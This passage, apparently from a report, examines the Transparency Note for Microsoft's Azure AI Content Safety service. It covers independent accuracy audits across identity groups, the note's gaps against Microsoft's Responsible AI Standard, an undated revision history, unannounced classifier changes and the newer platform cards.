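Results also differed between the groups that the texts were about. Hartmann and colleagues measured how reliably a service scores hateful texts above harmless ones, where guessing would give 50%. On ToxiGen, Content Moderator scored 71% for texts about women but 49% for texts about LGBTQIA+ people. The researchers read a sample of its errors and attributed 27% of the false positives to neutral sentences that mentioned an identity group and 28% of the false negatives to implicit hate.

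Customers can reuse one of the audit's methods on the current service. Hartmann and colleagues changed only the identity term in a sentence and compared the scores. A customer could submit "My neighbor is straight" and "My neighbor is gay" and check whether the hate rating changes. This is an easy way to begin the checks across groups that Microsoft asks for. Customers who moderate pictures have less evidence to draw on, because none of these studies tested the image classifier.

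### Local testing and a published baseline

The test results support Microsoft's case for local testing, because the service's score for a single language can more than double from one dataset to another. Customers also differ in what they want to allow. When Microsoft launched the service, it said a gaming platform would probably set different standards for violent language than a classroom would.

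Published figures can also mislead. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, reports that its Perspective moderation service scores 97% to 99% on a measure of how well it separates toxic from harmless text. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored 97.2% on a dataset that Jigsaw had published, but 70.2% to 82.9% on the other three.

Hartmann and colleagues nevertheless want providers to publish more, including model cards (standard descriptions of a model and its test results), known weaknesses and guidance on thresholds. Their argument is stronger than Microsoft's. Microsoft's reason for giving no figures explains why a single number would be inadequate, but Microsoft could publish error rates by language, category and threshold on named datasets and still tell customers to do their own tests. The Perspective example also supports publishing figures, since outsiders could check Jigsaw's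 only because Jigsaw had published them.

A baseline would help customers rule out an unsuitable service before they paid people to label thousands of comments. If Microsoft repeated the tests after each update, customers could also see whether the service had become worse for their language. They cannot easily get this information elsewhere because, according to *SITO*, independent evidence on the errors of commercial safety services is scarce, and even scarcer outside English.

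## The Responsible AI Standard and the Note's revision history

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, which sets requirements for the company's teams when they build and release AI systems, requires more evidence than the Note gives customers. Version 2, from June 2022, requires a Transparency Note for every platform service that Microsoft offers to outside customers or partners. Microsoft has published Transparency Notes since 2019 and counted 33 of them in its 2024 report on responsible AI.

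### What version 2 requires

Microsoft (2022) wrote the Standard because its product teams needed concrete guidance and laws had not caught up with the risks of AI. Version 2 has 17 goals, and several of the requirements under them specify what a Transparency Note must contain. The table compares the most relevant of these requirements with the Note's November 2024 text.

| Requirement | What Microsoft must include | What the Note contains |
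|---|---|---|
| A3.6 | Intended uses, and evidence that the system is fit for each one | Five intended uses, no test results |
| T2.2 | Capabilities, uses, settings and limitations, with evidence of accuracy and how far it generalizes | Most of these, but no evidence of accuracy |
| F1.9 | Demographic groups for which performance may miss Microsoft's targets | Advice to test across groups, no groups named |
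| RS1.9 | Results of reliability tests, and unsupported uses | General limitations, no results or list of unsupported uses |

Requirement A3.6 comes after several steps that a team must complete before release: defining the problem the system should solve, choosing performance measures, setting the results required for release and recording the actual results. If Microsoft followed these steps for Content Safety, it has test results that it did not put in the Note.

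Under Requirement A3.7, if an intended use lacks evidence, Microsoft must either withdraw the use from its customer materials and tell current customers, close the gap, or discontinue the system. It must also revise the documentation and publish the new version.

The missing demographic information is harder to judge. Microsoft has to name a demographic group only if performance for that group may fall short of a target, so customers cannot tell from the Note whether Microsoft tested for shortfalls and found none or didn't test for them.

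### Whether general guidance counts as evidence

Microsoft could defend the Note by citing the wording of A3.6, because version 2 of the Standard does not define "evidence" or require numbers. It could argue that a description of the four harm categories shows why the service suits a site with a hate-speech problem, and that a customer's own test is better evidence than any benchmark. Microsoft also removed internal links, references and examples from the public version of the Standard, and these may have explained what counts as evidence.

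This defense is weak. A description of what a classifier should detect is not evidence that the classifier detects it. Local tests are valuable, but customers run them, usually after choosing the service, and A3.6 makes Microsoft responsible for providing its own evidence.

Requirement T2.2 also undermines Microsoft's reason for leaving out accuracy figures, which is that no single estimate would apply to every use. T2.2 requires Microsoft to publish evidence of accuracy and describe how far the results apply to uses it did not test, so the Standard already allows for results that don't apply to every customer.

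An adequate entry for gaming could be short. To use invented numbers, Microsoft might report that on 5,000 English chat messages from three games, with a threshold of 4, the service missed 12% of the harmful messages and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones, and that it had not tested other languages. A customer could use figures like these even if its own game were quite different.

On a plain reading, the 2024 Note falls short of A3.6 for all five intended uses. The problem is worst for fake reviews and misinformation, which the harm categories don't cover. Microsoft could fix that by deleting a few words. For hate speech and pornography, it would need to publish results that it may already have.

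It is unknown whether Microsoft's reviewers considered the Note adequate. The Standard is an internal policy that gives customers no way to appeal. Teams refer unresolved problems to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI.

### Reconstructing the revisions

The 14 November 2024 text is the only full version of the Note with a firm date, and it has no change log. Most of the Note's earlier history therefore has to be inferred from that text and the service's release notes.

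The Note's date of first publication is unknown. If Microsoft followed version 2 of the Standard, the Note existed by May 2023, when outside customers could first use the service in preview. Under Requirement T2.3, teams must review and update their documentation every year, and whenever they add uses, change functionality, move to a new release stage or learn something new about performance. General availability in October 2023 should have prompted a review.

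Later additions are easier to date. The passages on custom categories probably date from May 2024, when Microsoft first released that feature, or later. They mention a training dataset with positive and negative samples, which fits the July 2024 version. The entry on multimodal detection probably dates from around the public preview in September 2024. Microsoft therefore seems to have revised the Note at least once between May and November 2024.

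Some of the wording may be older and come from another document. Microsoft explains accuracy by comparing human judgment with "system recognized entities", but Content Safety rates content and doesn't recognize entities such as people and places. A Transparency Note for a language service is a likely source. The puzzling "100%" beside severity level 6 would also make more sense for a confidence score.

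Microsoft's release notes, in a copy from November 2024, give the dates in this table.

| Date | Release | In the Note of November 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Text and image detection (preview) | Yes |
| November 2023 | Jailbreak risk detection; protected material detection for text (previews) | No |
| March 2024 | Prompt Shields; groundedness detection (previews) | No |
| May 2024 | Custom categories, rapid version (preview) | Yes, but without naming the version |
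| July 2024 | Custom categories, standard version (preview) | Yes, but without naming the version |
| August 2024 | Prompt Shields; protected material detection for text (general availability) | No |
| September 2024 | Multimodal detection (preview) | Yes, for hate only |
| September 2024 | Groundedness correction; protected material detection for code (previews) | No |

A slow update cannot explain these gaps, because Microsoft covered multimodal detection within about two months of its preview but left out Prompt Shields, which had been in preview since March and generally available since August. Under T2.3, the preview and the general release of Prompt Shields were each a reason to update the Note.

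The omitted features all deal with problems specific to generative AI. Microsoft may have meant the Note to cover only the detection of harmful content and planned to describe the other detectors elsewhere, but it did not say so in the Note, whose title covers the whole service.

Protected material detection checks whether a model's output reproduces known text, such as song lyrics, or known code from GitHub. The code version's index stopped at 6 November 2021, so it was almost three years out of date when Microsoft released it. Microsoft warned of this in the release notes, but a customer who read only the Note would not have learned that the detector existed or that it could not recognize recent code.

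The release notes also have flaws. In October 2024, Microsoft announced that it would retire older versions of the API "effective January 28, 2024", probably meaning 2025.

Microsoft also rewrites old entries without marking the change. In a July 2024 copy of the March entry, Microsoft described Prompt Shields as detecting "User Prompt injection attacks", but by November it had changed the phrase to "prompt attacks". The edit is trivial, but it is better documented than any change to the Note because two dated copies exist to compare.

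Translations sometimes lag behind the English, so they could help to recover earlier wording, but they are poor evidence of the current wording. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* stated that translations of that page were only for convenience and that the US English version was definitive.

The service kept changing after November 2024. According to the analyst firm ESG's *AI Content Safety Controls for Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft announced "spotlighting" (an addition to Prompt Shields) and a check on whether AI agents stick to their assigned tasks at its 2025 Build conference. In July 2025, Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* still marked the rapid version of custom categories as a preview, more than a year after its release.

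Under version 2, the Note was due for another review by November 2025. It is unconfirmed whether Microsoft did this review or changed the text.

### Eight languages and 1,000 characters

The Note lists eight languages, while Microsoft's catalog entry of January 2026 advertises support for "more than 100 languages". The Note's list looks out of date, but the figures could both be right if the classifiers accept text in more than 100 languages and Microsoft has properly trained and tested them in only eight.

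Microsoft may have copied the larger number of languages by mistake from the page for its translation service. In the same catalog entry, it promises not to store user data "after the translation process", but Content Safety does not translate anything.

Even if the number is right, "support" for a language does not guarantee accuracy. Tests by Tasawong and colleagues showed weak results for Burmese.

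It is unclear whether the limit of 1,000 characters per text call still applies. Even in 2024, it was low compared with the 10,000 characters Microsoft allowed for a prompt in Prompt Shields. Customers can check by sending a harmless 1,500-character text and seeing whether the service returns an error.

### Changes to the classifiers between versions

Microsoft can change the classifiers without publishing a new version of the Note. The Note does not identify any classifier by name or version number. It also contains no accuracy figures, so most of its statements would remain true even if a retrained classifier rated the same comments differently.

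Microsoft has confirmed that it makes such changes. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (1 September 2026) describes broader, more precise classifiers for disallowed content and improvements to Prompt Shields over the previous year. The report does not give dates for the changes or their effect on error rates.

One customer may have noticed a change as it happened. In *Updates to content filtering?*, Donoher (2025) described an application that used GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI to convert incident reports into structured data. The reports mentioned injuries, and in July 2025 the content filter blocked one prompt for suspected self-harm about 60% of the time. A few weeks later the prompt went through consistently, although Donoher had not changed it, the model or the filter settings.

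A volunteer moderator on Microsoft's question forum replied that Microsoft can adjust the classifiers without changing the API version and publishes no changelog for them. The moderator does not speak for Microsoft, but the reply fits what Donoher saw.

Chance is an unlikely explanation if Donoher repeated the test often enough, but Donoher does not give the number of attempts. If each attempt had a 60% chance of being blocked, ten in a row would succeed only about once in 10,000 times. A change in GPT-4's behavior could also have affected the result, because the filter checks the model's answers too. It is also possible that the filter did not run, since Donoher's evidence was a success code, which Azure OpenAI returns even when the filter fails.

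In this case the change helped, because an injury report isn't a sign of self-harm. Another change could let through content that a customer expects the service to block. Version 2 of the Standard requires teams to document how they will notify customers of changes to a system, but it does not require notice of every new classifier.

Customers can detect changes to the classifier by running a fixed set of labeled examples every week or month. Testing only after they change their own application would miss Microsoft's updates. If the ratings shift while the examples and settings stay the same, customers have good reason to suspect a new classifier and recheck their thresholds.

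### The re-engineered Standard

Microsoft's 2026 report also describes a new version of the Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft wrote the first version in 2019 and updated it in 2022. It added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and guidance on subjects such as AI agents and persistent memory in 2024 and 2025. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams then worked on the new version, which Microsoft calls "re-engineered".

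The new Standard has a chapter on developing AI and, for the first time, one on deploying other companies' AI applications. The developer chapter distinguishes between models, platform services and applications, and sets core requirements for each. The first is to "know" the technology, meaning that a team works out which capabilities or uses call for extra checks.

Scenario requirements apply on top of these to some cases, such as frontier models, AI agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. Content Safety would presumably have to meet the core requirements for platform services. If Microsoft counted Content Safety's checks on agents as an agentic capability, the scenario requirements for agents might apply too. A companion chatbot would face different scenario requirements, including measures to keep users from becoming emotionally entangled with it.

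This arrangement lets Microsoft add rules for a new kind of system without rewriting the rest. Microsoft plans to update the requirements regularly. Its report describes the structure of the new Standard but does not give the wording of each requirement, so customers cannot tell whether the Standard kept the requirement in A3.6 for evidence of each intended use, or the yearly review in T2.3.

### Platform cards

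Along with the new Standard, Microsoft introduced templates for application cards and platform cards. It reports publishing 20 cards since January 2026 but doesn't say how many are of each type. Regulation, academic research, and customer requests for concrete guidance on responsible use all influenced the templates.

The cards have not yet replaced Transparency Notes. In April 2026, Microsoft still called its document on Foundry's risk and safety evaluations a Transparency Note, and a May 2026 copy of its document for the consumer version of Copilot has the same name.

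A May 2026 copy of the platform card for Microsoft Discovery gives an idea of what a card for Content Safety might look like. Discovery is a platform on which AI agents help scientists and engineers with research. Its card covers some subjects that the Note leaves out.

| Subject | Content Safety Note (November 2024) | Discovery platform card (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Five types of online business | Four groups of industries, with expected benefits |
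| Prohibited uses | No list, only a reference to a code of conduct | Four, including weapons development and bypassing safety systems |
| Underlying models | None named | Three OpenAI models named |
| Evaluation | Instructions for customers' own tests | Description of Microsoft's tests |
| Test scores | None | None |

The section on evaluations is the biggest improvement. Microsoft tested Discovery with harmless and hostile prompts about copyright, harmful content, jailbreaks and groundedness. It reviewed the labels by hand and compared the results with those of a baseline model and the previous release. Customers would learn from a similar account for Content Safety which languages and kinds of content Microsoft had tested.

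The card names the measures Microsoft used, including "Content Safety Classification Accuracy" and the rate at which jailbreaks failed, but doesn't give the scores or the number of prompts.

The tests also have little to do with Discovery's intended uses. Microsoft recommends the platform for developing battery materials and finding drug candidates, but it tested safety and faithfulness to sources, not whether the platform helps researchers develop better batteries or drugs. If the requirement in A3.6 still applies, this card does not meet it either. A card for Content Safety with the same sections would improve on the 2024 Note, but it would need to include results to help a customer choose a service.

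Discovery's card is more specific about settings. For the release it describes, the filter thresholds are medium for violence, hate and sexual content and high for self-harm. If "high" means the filter blocks only high-severity content, Discovery is more permissive about self-harm than the usual default of medium in all four categories. Microsoft does not explain the choice, but customers can see and test it.

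There is no sign that a card had replaced the Content Safety Note by September 2026. On 3 September, Microsoft's *Principles and approach* still listed Azure AI Content Safety under "Transparency documents", a heading that could cover either a Note or a card. The short description in that listing mentions text, image and multimodal detection and custom categories, which are the features in the 2024 Note, but not Prompt Shields or groundedness detection. This suggests the Note was still in place and had not changed much, although Microsoft could have updated the document without changing the description.
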